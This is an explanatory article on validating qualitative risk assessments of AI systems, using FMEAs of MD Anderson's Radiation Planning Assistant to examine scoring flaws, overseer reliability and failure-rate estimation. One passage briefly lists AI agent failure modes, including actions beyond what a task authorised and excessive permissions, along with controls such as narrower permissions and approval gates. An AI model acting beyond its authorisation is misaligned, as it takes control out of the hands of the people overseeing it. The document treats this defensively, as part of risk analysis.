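# Validating qualitative risk assessments of AI systems and the reliability of human oversight as a safety control

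## What a risk assessment of an AI system claims, and what it asks of the overseer

A risk assessment of an AI system is a structured judgement about how the system could cause harm, how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Hospitals, carmakers and plant operators need one before they put a system to work, usually before anyone has counted its failures. So most assessments are qualitative, meaning that people who know the work sort each possible failure into categories such as "rare" or "severe". Many assessments also assume that a person, the overseer, will notice the AI's errors and act on them in time.

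### Hazard, harm and control

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Its American edition, AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), notes that makers of other products might use the process, and the terms also apply well to those products.

When a pan of water is boiling on a stove, the water is a hazard, which the standard defines as a potential source of harm. If a toddler comes within reach of the handle, there is a hazardous situation, meaning a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. A scald would be the harm. The standard's definition of harm, which the software vendor Scilife reproduces in a glossary, also includes damage to property or the environment. Severity is a measure of the possible consequences of a hazard, which here range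 from a red patch to a skin graft.

The pan example has two likelihoods. The hazard likelihood is how often somebody leaves boiling water on the front burner, and the consequence likelihood is the chance that a child gets scalded once the pan is there. A control is anything that prevents the hazard, stops it from leading to harm or lessens the harm. Using the back burner and holding the burn under cold water are both controls. So is a parent who stands by and watches, although few parents know how often they look away.

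In the medical standard, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO (2026), in draft guidance on applying that standard to machine learning, warns that general AI standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An AI project going over budget would be a risk under that broader definition but not under the medical one. The guidance, published in June 2026, excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI.

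The word "hazard" fits AI a little awkwardly. The standard lists incorrect information as an example, but Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* points out that a wrong display injures nobody directly. It is one link in a chain of causes, so many companies define hazards more narrowly. The broad definition is more useful for AI. If the wrong output (or the wrong input that the AI acts on) counts as the hazard, the overseer's check falls between the hazard and the harm, where a team can examine it separately.

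### The Radiation Planning Assistant

Before radiotherapy, someone has to outline the tumour and the nearby organs on a CT scan, a job known as contouring. Someone then has to work out how the machine will deliver the dose. The Radiation Planning Assistant is a web-based tool that does both. The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center developed it for clinics with too few specialists, mainly in low- and middle-income countries. Court, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Radiation Planning Assistant*, set out the workflow:

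1. A user at the clinic fills in a Service Request, which is the plan order. It gives the prescribed dose and the treatment targets, and a radiation oncologist must accept it.
2. A clinical user uploads the patient's CT scan, looks through it, answers some questions meant to catch errors, and accepts it.
3. The tool draws the contours and makes the plan. For simpler treatments it does this in one go. For complex ones it stops after contouring, so that the user can correct the outlines before planning starts.
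4. The clinic imports the plan into its own planning system and recalculates the dose, since the tool works with standard beams that may not match the local machine. The clinical team reviews the plan and edits it where necessary.
5. The plan passes through the clinic's ordinary quality checks, including review by a physicist. The clinic also uploads the final version, and the tool compares it with the original.

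That last comparison detects files that changed in transfer between systems, but not a plan that was wrong from the start, because both copies would contain the same mistake.

Many of the errors that matter later concern the safety margin. A plan has to cover more than the tumour, because patients never lie in quite the same position twice and organs shift from day to day. Planners therefore add a few millimetres around the tissue they mean to treat, and call the enlarged shape the planning target volume. The edge of the target can drift out of the beam if the margin is too small, and healthy tissue receives unnecessary radiation if it is too large.

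Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, used a standard prostate cancer margin of 4 mm at the back, toward the rectum, and 6 mm in every other direction. They worked with a prototype, not yet in clinical use, in which the user types the margins into the Service Request. For some patients, they deliberately entered 3 mm in every direction. The tool accepted the number, drew a volume that was too small and produced a competent plan for it.

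A plan with margins that are too small can still meet its dose targets when it is checked against its own volume. The clinic required at least 98% of the prostate volume to receive 57 gray (the unit of absorbed dose), and the median plan achieved 59.0. When the plans were checked against the volume that the standard margins would have produced, the median fell to 56.2 gray, below the limit. For the pelvic lymph nodes, it fell from 44.9 to 41.8, below the required 44.65. A reviewer who reads only the plan's own dose figures would miss the error. To catch it, the reviewer must notice that an outline is a few millimetres too close to the organ inside it.

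In the terms of the kitchen example, the 3 mm entry is the hazard. The hazardous situation begins when the patient lies down to be treated with that plan, and the harm would be a cancer that comes back because its edge got too little radiation. The controls include the limits on what the form accepts (which let 3 mm through), the oncologist's approval of the order, and the reviews afterwards.

### Judgement in place of measured rates

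A clinic would measure the rate of wrong margins by dividing the number of wrong entries by the number of plans it ordered. In a qualitative assessment, assessors instead use what they know to choose a rating from an ordered scale, on which a 4 is worse than a 3 but nobody has fixed by how much. AAMI openly presents ISO 14971 as a framework for applying "experience, insight and judgment" systematically.

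*Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* (Court, Smit and colleagues, 2026) shows how far informed people can differ on such a scale. The researchers asked ChatGPT to suggest improvements to the Radiation Planning Assistant's screens, then had the developers and 13 people at a user meeting score each suggestion from 0 (not a usability problem) to 4 (a catastrophe). The users' scores ranged widely. The developers had agreed on 0 for a suggestion to let clinics view the upload logs, but 38% of the users gave it a 3 or more, meaning high priority, and some explained that they would need the logs in an audit. The scale rated usability, so this is not direct evidence about ratings of patient harm, but both kinds of rating rely on experienced people using an ordered scale, with no count to check their scores against.

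A rating also doesn't show how much the assessor knew. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), a paper by safety specialists at the energy company Equinor, uses a definition of risk with three parts: the consequences, the uncertainty about them, and the knowledge behind both. If an assessment leaves out that knowledge, its reader can't tell whether a rating of "rare" came from a physicist who has checked thousands of plans or a manager who has watched a demonstration.

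### Why the operating record is missing

The most obvious reason is that the systems are new. When FDA (2023), the US regulator of medical devices, cleared the Radiation Planning Assistant in May 2023, the clinical evidence was retrospective and came from five sites, with 45 to 86 patients for each type of treatment. The tool launched in the summer of 2024, according to MD Anderson's *Radiation Planning Assistant* (2024). In an interview with Kovalchuk, Court and colleagues (2026), *Global spotlight editorial*, the tool's lead developer says that the first large prospective study, the ARCHERY trial, enrolled nearly 1,000 patients. The trial's first results came out in mid-2026, so a hospital that wanted to adopt the tool at launch had to judge the risk about two years before they were available.

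The problem is worse when failures are rare. If a dangerous failure occurs in one plan in 1,000, there is a 92% chance that it never appears in a sample of 86 patients, the largest in the clearance file. Even a sample of 1,000 would miss it more than a third of the time. The same shortage affects the data used to train models. Ringstad and colleagues observe that industrial plants have plenty of data on normal operation and little on abnormal events, so a model trained to detect abnormal events has seen hardly any examples of them.

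A system's safety record becomes weaker evidence as the system changes. According to ISO's guidance, a model can need retraining after a period of use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) state in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence applies to the exact configuration that produced it, and that a change of model, prompt, tool or workflow calls for retesting whatever the change affects. The people working with the tool are part of that configuration. The developers of the Radiation Planning Assistant wrote in 2023 that they expected to move complex treatments to the one-step workflow eventually. That would remove the pause in which a user corrects the contours, so a good safety record built up with the pause would be weak evidence about the tool without it.

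A tool's record in one place or use may also not carry over to another. MD Anderson trained the tool mostly on its own patients in Houston, but it is intended for clinics with different equipment and often different patients. Jianrong Dai, a medical physicist in Beijing, told Kovalchuk and colleagues that a planning model can normally be used only for patients with the same tumour type and treatment technology as those in its training data. Results for one cancer may not hold for another. In ARCHERY, the tool planned to a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and in 85% of prostate cases, according to ecancer's *AI tool for radiotherapy can support the global effort* (2026).

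Incident reports only partly fill this gap. Pan and colleagues point out that organisations rarely record exposure, meaning the miles driven, hours worked or plans made. Without that record, a list of ten reported errors does not show whether they occurred in 200 plans or 200,000.

### Two questions inside the word "reliable"

People ask whether an AI risk assessment is reliable and whether human oversight is reliable. Because both questions use the same word, it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

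An assessment earns trust if a second team would reach much the same result (repeatability) and if its findings match the real system's failures and risks (validity). An overseer earns trust by catching errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when a risk calls for it, and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a physicist who signs every plan improves safety only if some of the bad plans are corrected or stopped.

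A risk rating depends partly on how reliable the assessors assume human oversight to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users enter a wrong margin in one plan out of 200, and that the assessment team believes reviewers catch nine out of ten of these errors. One patient in 2,000 then receives treatment with the wrong margin, and the team rates this harm "rare". If reviewers really catch five out of ten, the figure is one in 400, five times higher, although the software and the users' typing errors are the same. A second team might well confirm the original rating because it assumed the same attentive physicist, so agreement between assessors is not evidence of how reliable the overseer is.

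Assumptions of this kind appear in official documents. In the head and neck tests for the tool's clearance, MD Anderson measured recall, the share of the true target that the tool's outline covers. The tool passed if the 25th percentile was at least 0.7, so it could have missed more than 30% of the target in nearly a quarter of patients and still passed. The summary that FDA published acknowledges that low recall could lead to a plan that misses the target, and adds that users should review and edit the contours. The clearance covers the tool's use only if the clinic imports every contour and plan into its own system for review, editing and a final dose calculation. This makes the reviewer part of the safety argument. Radiotherapy has always depended on such reviews, so relying on them is not improper, but that pass mark is hard to defend if reviewers miss many errors.

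Ringstad and colleagues think the problem is general. They believe proposed approaches to AI risk rely too heavily on people as the last barrier and assume that meaningful oversight is possible. Gaube and colleagues add that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. Reviewers using the Radiation Planning Assistant do have a means, since they can reject a plan. But according to the clearance summary, users cannot easily edit the tool's most complex plans, so a clinic that rejects one must delete it and plan again by its own methods. The tool exists because many clinics lack the staff for that work.

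Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers catch the tool's errors. Risk analyses of the tool have often ranked data entry mistakes as the most likely failure. Court and colleagues tested whether physicists caught wrong margins, and concluded that clinics could not rely on the physics review to catch them.

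## Listing and ranking the ways an AI system can fail

The risk analyses of the Radiation Planning Assistant used failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. In FMEA, a team splits a process into steps, lists how each step could go wrong, and scores those failures so that it can deal with the worst first. Military and industrial engineers developed the method, and hospitals now use it widely.

### An FMEA from start to finish

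*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) contains an early FMEA of the tool, including the scores for its worst failures.

A team must first decide what to assess. This team assessed a single treatment, a simple four-beam technique for cervical cancer, from the planning CT scan to the physician's approval of the plan. It assumed a clinic that follows the American College of Radiology's accreditation rules, which include a physicist's review of the plan. Both choices limit how the results can be reused. The assessment does not cover the prostate margins described earlier, and a clinic with no physicist to review plans would need different scores.

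The next job is to map the process. Three medical physicists and a radiation oncologist broke the work into 30 steps in four groups: taking the scan, filling in the order, creating the plan and approving it. Only the third group runs without people, so most of the map describes what staff do.

The physicists then examined how each step could fail and found 68 failure modes with 113 causes. They scored each cause separately because a check that catches one cause may miss another. Six physicists at four centres in South Africa and Botswana, who expected to use the tool, compared the list with their own practice and found no substantial discrepancies.

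It helps to look for causes in the data, the model, the interface, the user and the organisation. The 2019 analysis has an example of each:

- Data: a wire on the patient's skin shows up on the scan and looks like one of the markers that staff use to aim the beams.
- Model: the algorithm that shapes the beams puts an edge in the wrong place.
- Interface: the order form comes with a default prescription, and a physician who wants a different dose forgets to change it.
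- User: the physician does not review the plan thoroughly.
- Organisation: colleagues share a login, so somebody without the authority to approve an order approves it.

Kisling and colleagues attribute the default prescription to human error. A team that blames the user will think of training, but it might remove the default if it blamed the form instead.

Each cause then gets three scores from 1 to 10: occurrence (how often it happens), severity (how bad the result is if nobody catches it) and detection (how likely it is to go unnoticed, so a higher score is worse). The product of the three is the risk priority number, or RPN. The physicists agreed on every score as a group, using scales the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommended in 2016. They had some data on faults in the algorithms, from about 500 patients' scans. A fault that turned up twice got an occurrence score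 of 6, which means a rate below 0.5%. Most of the listed failures never turned up, so the team relied on experience for those.

The team then added controls and scored everything again. Some of the new checks were automatic: the software repeated a step by a second method and flagged any disagreement, or compared a result with the range it should fall in. Others were prompts that took a person through particular items, such as whether the scan covered enough of the patient. These are five of the highest-ranked rows, before and after:

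| Failure and cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection, before → after | RPN, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming point misread because of stray markers | 7 | 9 | 8 → 5 | 504 → 315 |
| Beam edge (jaw) misplaced by the algorithm | 10 | 7 | 6 → 4 | 420 → 280 |
| No comprehensive review by the physician | 3 | 10 | 10 → 10 | 300 → 300 |
| Scan too narrow because of human error | 5 | 8 | 7 → 6 | 280 → 240 |
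| Default prescription left in by mistake | 4 | 9 | 7 → 7 | 252 → 252 |

Across all the causes, the mean RPN fell from 91 to 68 and the maximum from 504 to 315. The number of causes scoring 200 or more fell from 15 to 7.

Those falls came entirely from the detection scores. The team rated each check as very, moderately or somewhat effective, and assumed that it would still miss 20%, 50% or 80%, respectively, of the failures that had previously gone unnoticed. For example, if ordinary review missed a failure 10% of the time, a "very effective" check would reduce that to 2%, and the team would look up the new score. The team chose the three percentages by consensus. Nobody had counted what the checks caught, so the drop from 91 to 68 is a forecast based on the team's estimates.

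The new checks did not change the score for failures in the physician's review. The team gave these failures an occurrence score of 3 because it thought physicians would seldom skip the review. But a bad plan could do severe harm, and a cursory review would be very hard to detect. This failure rose from fourth to second in the ranking because two others dropped below it.

I would expect even 300 to understate it.

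An FMEA scores each failure as though no others had occurred, but the physician's review is one of the checks that catch a misplaced beam edge. When that review fails, several other failures become harder to catch at once, and the worksheet has no column for this. The scores from before the new checks also included the benefit of human review, because they were based on a clinic where a physicist looks at the plan.

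### The second analysis of the same tool

Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021), in *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, reviewed the tool again with a wider team that included physicists, a physician, radiation therapists, treatment planners, quality staff and the tool's developers. The team met twenty times for 90 minutes and listed 290 failure modes, of which 164 also occur in manual planning and 126 were unique to work with the tool. According to a review by De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues (2024), *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group concerned the steps in which users edit, review and upload contours.

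The ten highest-ranked failures came from operator errors, software errors and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself. The team set a risk priority number (RPN) of 125 as its threshold for action, and 21 failures exceeded it. In response, the developers removed unnecessary entries from the screens and changed the training to stress reviewing the tool's output. When the team scored the failures again, the mean RPN had fallen from 56.3 to 33.7 and the maximum from 486 to 288.

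The drop in mean RPN from 91 in 2019 to 56.3 does not show that the tool had become safer, because the mean depends on how finely a team divides the work. Listing a hundred extra trivial failures would lower it without protecting any patients. Nealon and colleagues also took the fall after their changes as evidence that FMEA reduces risk. Removing an entry box does remove the typing errors that people made in it, but it would take an experiment, not a lower score from the team that made the change, to show whether the new training makes people review plans better.

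*Multicentre prospective risk analysis* (2025), another group's study of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow, reached a similar conclusion. The assessors rated the technical parts of the workflow as low risk and the points where people interact with it as higher risk. They worried that staff would misjudge the output in cases the system handles poorly and gradually lose their own planning skills.

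### What changes for machine learning

In the 2019 worksheet, the entry for a model fault is often just "algorithm error". A hospital can seldom be more specific about software it did not build, but the developer can. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) treats building a model as a series of steps, each of which can fail. Its authors work at the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland.

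Their process has eleven steps, running from the request for data through collection, cleaning, training and tuning to deployment and feedback from the field. Scoring, ranking and assigning an owner to each action all stay as they are in an ordinary FMEA. The difference is in four columns that the authors have already filled in: the step, its failure modes, their causes, and the good practice that might control them. A team therefore starts from a stock list and adapts it. Some typical entries:

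- Data collection takes so long that the season changes, and the model trains on conditions that no longer apply. The request for data should specify season, place and weather.
- The test data derive from the training data, so the results look better than they should. The team should collect an independent set.
- The model goes on learning after release and picks up something that nobody has tested. The developer should switch this kind of learning off.

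Some of the suggested remedies only loosely match the failures they are paired with. For delays in importing data, the remedy is to check the data's quality, which would not speed up the import. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs to be demonstrated on a real project, and they intend it as one part of a wider safety case.

The template includes little about the person who will review the model's output, so it cannot replace an analysis like Kisling's. The two complement each other, because an effect in the developer's worksheet is a cause in the clinic's. Suppose a model outlines the pelvic bones of patients with artificial hips badly because the developer trained it on very few of them. In the clinic's worksheet, the row for misplaced beam edges covers this problem only under the general label "algorithm error". A clinic that has seen the developer's worksheet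 can tell its reviewers to check the model's output more carefully for patients with artificial hips.

An FMEA needs more rows for AI agents, which use software tools and take actions by themselves. Pan and colleagues include corrupted memory, actions beyond what the task authorised, and information lost when one agent hands work to another. Their summary table lists each failure's typical causes, the signals that would reveal it, and the controls, but gives no scores. For example, an attempt to delete something might reveal that an agent has excessive permissions, and the controls include narrower permissions, a separate gate that approves actions, and a way to undo them. The column of signals would improve any FMEA, because a team that cannot name what an overseer would see has no grounds for a low detection score.

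### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Multiplication treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a 4, although the scores only put failures in order.

A mild failure that happens often, with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 8, has an RPN of 192. A grave failure that happens rarely, with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detection 8, has the same RPN. If the team decides that it has underrated the severity of both by one point, the mild failure's RPN rises by 64 to 256 and the grave failure's by only 24 to 216, so the mild failure now ranks above the grave one.

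RPNs are also unevenly spread. They run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different values are possible, according to an article in Quality Digest. None falls between 900 and 1,000, and 24 different combinations of scores give 72.

This affects real rankings. In the 2019 analysis, poor patient positioning had a severity of 4 and an RPN of 168, which put it above a prescription wrongly changed from the default, with a severity of 9 and an RPN of 162. Reliability engineers have long known about the problem. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, a 2003 conference paper, calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

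Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The square where the two ratings meet gives the priority. Matrices are popular where data are scarce (*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, 2021), but they have a similar weakness. Cox analysed them mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

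A risk matrix can rank a failure with a smaller expected loss above one with a larger expected loss. For example, an invented matrix counts a likelihood above 50% as high and a loss above $50,000 as high. A failure with one high rating gets medium priority, and a failure with none gets low priority. A 65% chance of losing $10,000 is therefore a medium priority, with an expected loss of $6,500, while a 40% chance of losing $35,000 is a low priority, with an expected loss of $14,000.

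Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than choosing at random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. That pattern is common in safety work. Of the 22 causes that Kisling and colleagues rated 9 or 10 for severity, 20 had an occurrence score of 4 or less.

### The car industry's replacement

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations introduced "action priority" tables to replace the RPN. The team still gives three scores, but it looks up the combination in a table that rates the priority as high, medium or low. High means that the team must act, medium that it should, and low that it could. Severity counts most in the table and detection least. *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* (Kornek and Bert, 2024) adapts the idea to the scoring scales that radiotherapy clinics use.

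Occurrence counts for more than detection, so preventing an error improves the rating more than claiming that overseers will catch it. Favoring prevention is sensible for AI systems whose overseers nobody has tested.

Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) compared the two rankings in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 failure modes. The main comparison used the lowest occurrence score anyone gave, the highest severity score and the average detection score. The older approach, which selects the top quarter of RPNs plus anything with a severity of 8 or more, picked out 30 failure modes. Action priority picked out 7 of those 30 and took less than half the time.

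Another advantage of the tables is that a failure keeps its rating when the list changes. The Ontario group's list went from 46 failures to 37 and then to 63, and each change moved the boundary of the top quarter.

A shorter list is better only if it includes the right failures, which the study could not test. One of the 23 failures that action priority left out was a collision between the machine and a patient, which had a severity score of 9. Rangel and colleagues also thought that action priority was less sensitive to differences in scoring, but their figures are mixed. Action priority selected 8 failures with average scores and 38 with the harshest scores. The older approach went from 24 to 30, partly because a top quarter of the list is a fixed number of failures.

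Neither ranking corrects an inaccurate score. The physicists disagreed most about the detection score, even after discussing it and writing down which checks it should count. None of the three scores reflects how many patients an error reaches before someone finds it, so Rangel and colleagues suggest adding a fourth that does. This score would matter for an AI tool because a fault in one version of a model can affect every clinic that uses it.

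A team can still use the numbers to decide what to discuss first. It should review every failure with a high severity score, even when the product of its scores is low, and record the reason for each score so that others can challenge it.

### Choosing among the methods

FMEA is one of several ways to search for hazards, and the others start from different places.

| Method | Starting point | Result | When it suits |
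|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each step or part | A ranked list of failures, causes and controls | The workflow is settled and the team knows it well |
| Hazard and operability study | The intended state of each flow or signal | Deviations from it, with causes and effects | AI reads or sets physical quantities in a plant |
| Fault tree | One outcome to avoid | The combinations of failures that produce it | A severe outcome has several barriers in front of it |
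| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | The people and machines that control the system | Unsafe actions and missing feedback | The system is new, or people and software share control |

The hazard and operability study comes from the chemical industry. The team takes each flow in turn, states what it should be, and applies guide words such as "no", "less", "reverse" and "late". If an AI controller sets the flow of coolant to a reactor, the team asks a different question for each word. The method is harder to apply to an output such as a tumour outline, because specialists disagree about the correct one.

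A fault tree starts from an outcome and works backwards to the events that could cause it. For a typing error to result in a patient being treated with margins that are too small, someone must enter the wrong figure, the form must accept it, the oncologist must approve the order, and the physicist must pass the plan. The tree joins these events with an AND gate, and uses OR gates where one event alone would be enough. It shows how many barriers an error must get through, but it does not help a team discover an outcome that nobody has thought of. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that analysts of complex systems often combine several techniques, for instance by using fault trees to work out how likely each safety barrier is to fail.

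STPA begins with a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. For each action, the team asks what happens if someone fails to take it, takes it wrongly, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stops too soon, or continues too long. When the action is a physician's approval of a plan, the team considers not only approval of a bad plan but also approval given before a colleague has finished correcting the contours.

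Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, used the method at Massachusetts General Hospital on a system that makes a new treatment plan while the patient lies on the table. They found 119 control actions and 496 ways those actions could be unsafe. Most arose from interactions between users and the system, and relatively few from a failure of the system itself. The most common causes were distraction or accidental omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%). The team met monthly for a year, and each member spent several hours on the work between meetings.

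STPA still requires analysts to judge how reliable the overseer is. Of 496 items, the team set aside the 257 that it thought existing checks would detect and looked for remedies only for the rest. If those checks are weaker than the team believed, some of the 257 should have stayed on the list.

### Does FMEA suit AI at all?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA and fault trees are the wrong tools for AI. Engineers devised them for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and it will fail again in the same circumstances until someone changes the design. A method that examines parts one at a time also misses harm that arises when every part works as intended. Khlaaf argues that machine learning makes these problems worse because designers determine how a model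 learns but not what it learns.

The argument is strongest against occurrence scores for model faults. A bearing wears out at an unpredictable moment, whereas a planning algorithm will usually make the same mistake every time it gets the same scan. A score of 6 for such a mistake describes how many test patients had scans that trigger it. A clinic with different patients could see a very different rate.

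The objection to FMEA is much weaker for the steps that people carry out. Staff do leave a default in place or skip part of a review some of the time, and going through the work step by step is a reasonable way to find where. Khlaaf also accepts that FMEA has a place within a broader framework, and recommends adding methods such as STPA to find harmful interactions. Foote and colleagues cite an earlier radiotherapy comparison that concluded that FMEA and STPA should not be expected to give the same results, and that STPA helps with new systems whose failure modes nobody yet knows.

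The wrong prostate margin shows why a team might want to use both FMEA and STPA. In an FMEA, the team would list the margin as a data entry error, score it, and probably count the physicist's review as a check. The team would use STPA to examine what the physicist sees during that review, which is a set of dose figures that look fine even though the margin is wrong.

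## Estimating how often a failure will occur without operating data

Until a tool goes into use, the occurrence scores in its FMEA are predictions. Developers of driverless cars face the same problem. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's decision about whether a new deployment is ready as a risk assessment. Before the cars start work, Waymo has to judge how much risk remains.

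### Substitutes for an operating record

A team can use six kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can support | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on representative past cases | A failure rate for the software, with a margin of error | Old cases may be tidier than new ones, and nobody is filling in orders in a hurry |
| Simulation | Whether the tool copes with rare or dangerous conditions | The failure rate depends on how often the designers included each condition |
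| Trial use, in which staff run the tool on new cases but do not act on its output | A rate for the local mix of cases, including data entry errors | Staff may take less care when nothing depends on the result, and trials are short |
| Records of similar systems | A plausible order of magnitude | The systems differ, and many failures go unreported |
| Structured expert judgement | A range, with some test of the experts who gave it | Experts can all be wrong in the same direction |
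| Unaided guess | A starting point for discussion | Nobody can tell a good guess from a bad one |

The order can vary. A trial on 300 of a clinic's own patients may be better evidence for that clinic than 500 old scans from another continent. Unlike archived scans, the trial can also measure how often doctors forget to change the default prescription.

Tests are strong evidence only if they resemble the real work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts on catastrophic AI risks. It concludes that benchmark results are most useful for showing whether a system has a capability, and are poor measures of how likely or serious the use of that capability would be in practice.

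Some machines do have good failure records. *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?* applies FMEA to the device whose metal leaves shape a radiotherapy beam. It bases occurrence scores on 16,855 tests of 11 machines over seven years, dividing failures by tests and looking up the percentage in a table. The radiotherapy team in *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* had a record of 210 errors from about 5,000 second checks of treatment plans. The team consulted these figures while scoring but did not use a formula to convert them into scores. The record also left out every error the second check missed, so it could only understate the true rate.

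Voluntary incident reports are even weaker evidence of how often failures occur. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drug safety advises against estimating frequency from the rate of spontaneous reports. Jackson and colleagues write that AI incident records seldom give enough detail to show what the AI contributed.

Many FMEAs rely on the bottom of the table. AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide*, written for medical physicists, tells teams to score from knowledge and experience and not to worry about finding the perfect score, because there isn't one. That is reasonable advice for getting started, but a score still needs a meaning specific enough for later data to contradict it. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2025) uses an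 occurrence scale that runs from "rare" to "frequent" without giving rates. A hospital that later counted three failures in 1,000 records could not tell whether the original score had been right.

### What 500 scans can show

In their 2019 FMEA of the Radiation Planning Assistant, Kisling and colleagues gave an occurrence score of 6, meaning a rate below 0.5%, to a software fault seen twice in about 500 past scans. The score matches the observed rate of 0.4%, but if that were the true rate, another 500 scans could easily have produced no failures, or four. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a one-sided 95% upper bound. Here the bound is about 1.3%, because at that rate a sample of 500 would contain two or fewer failures only 5% of the time. A lower bound calculated the same way is about 0.07%.

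On the team's scale, 0.07% is roughly a 4 and 1.3% is an 8. The same two failures are therefore compatible with any score from 4 to 8, so the failure's RPN could differ by a factor of two, and the data give no reason to prefer either extreme.

When no failures appear, the calculation is simpler. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. For 500 scans without a failure, the bound is 0.6%. The rule of three approximates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, for any series of more than 30 patients.

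A rate of 0.6% would score 7, so 500 clean scans are compatible with any score from 1 to 7.

On the 2019 worksheet, six software faults with a severity of 9 or 10 have an occurrence score of 1, meaning about one case in 10,000. Those scores are based on the physicists' experience. Supporting them by testing alone would have required about 30,000 scans without a failure. One of the six faults is a plan whose prescription does not match the order. Its risk priority number (RPN) was 50, but with an occurrence score of 7 it would be 350, higher than any on the final list.

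The physicists may well have been right, since they knew the algorithms and copying a prescription from a form into a plan is a simple job for software. But their score is based on that knowledge, and a reader who sees "tested on 500 scans" could easily think it is based on the tests.

There is also a limit to how low a rate larger records can show. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.a* describes an analysis of three treatment machines over three years in which the lowest detectable rate was 0.04%.

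All of these bounds account for chance variation in the sample, but not for test patients who differ from those in the clinic. Suppose the tool fails on every patient with an artificial hip, and two of the 500 test patients had one. In a clinic where one patient in 20 has an artificial hip, the failure rate would be 5%, about four times the upper bound. The bounds assume that future cases resemble the tested ones, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the software has not changed.

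They also assume that the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. A tester who read only the dose figures on the undersized prostate plans described earlier would have recorded no failures.

An upper bound can be the less cautious choice. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound on the false positive rate, but 5.3% using the paper's best estimate of that rate. A clinic that assumes too high a false alarm rate for an automatic plan check could similarly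 dismiss a real alarm. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that multiplying several 95% upper bounds together gives a result more pessimistic than a 95% bound.

### Updating the estimate when operating data arrive

Once the tool is in use, a team can use Bayes' rule to combine its earlier estimate, called the prior, with the new counts of failures and cases. A beta distribution is a convenient prior for a failure rate. Winkler and colleagues explain it as an imaginary record of *a* failures in *a* + *b* cases. The team updates it by adding the real failures and cases to the imaginary ones.

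The fault that appeared twice in 500 scans might then appear three times in a clinic's first 200 plans (an invented figure). If the team treats the old scans as fully equivalent to its own patients, its prior is 2 failures in 500. The updated estimate is 5 in 700, or 0.7%, and the occurrence score rises from 6 to 7.

If the team doubts that the old scans represent its patients, it might count each one as a tenth of a real case. The prior is then 0.2 failures in 50 cases, which still averages 0.4%, but the updated estimate is 3.2 failures in 250 cases, or 1.3%, which gives a score of 8. The clinic's own data alone would give 1.5%. The estimate depends heavily on how much the team trusts the old scans, so the team should choose the discount and write it down before the new data arrive.

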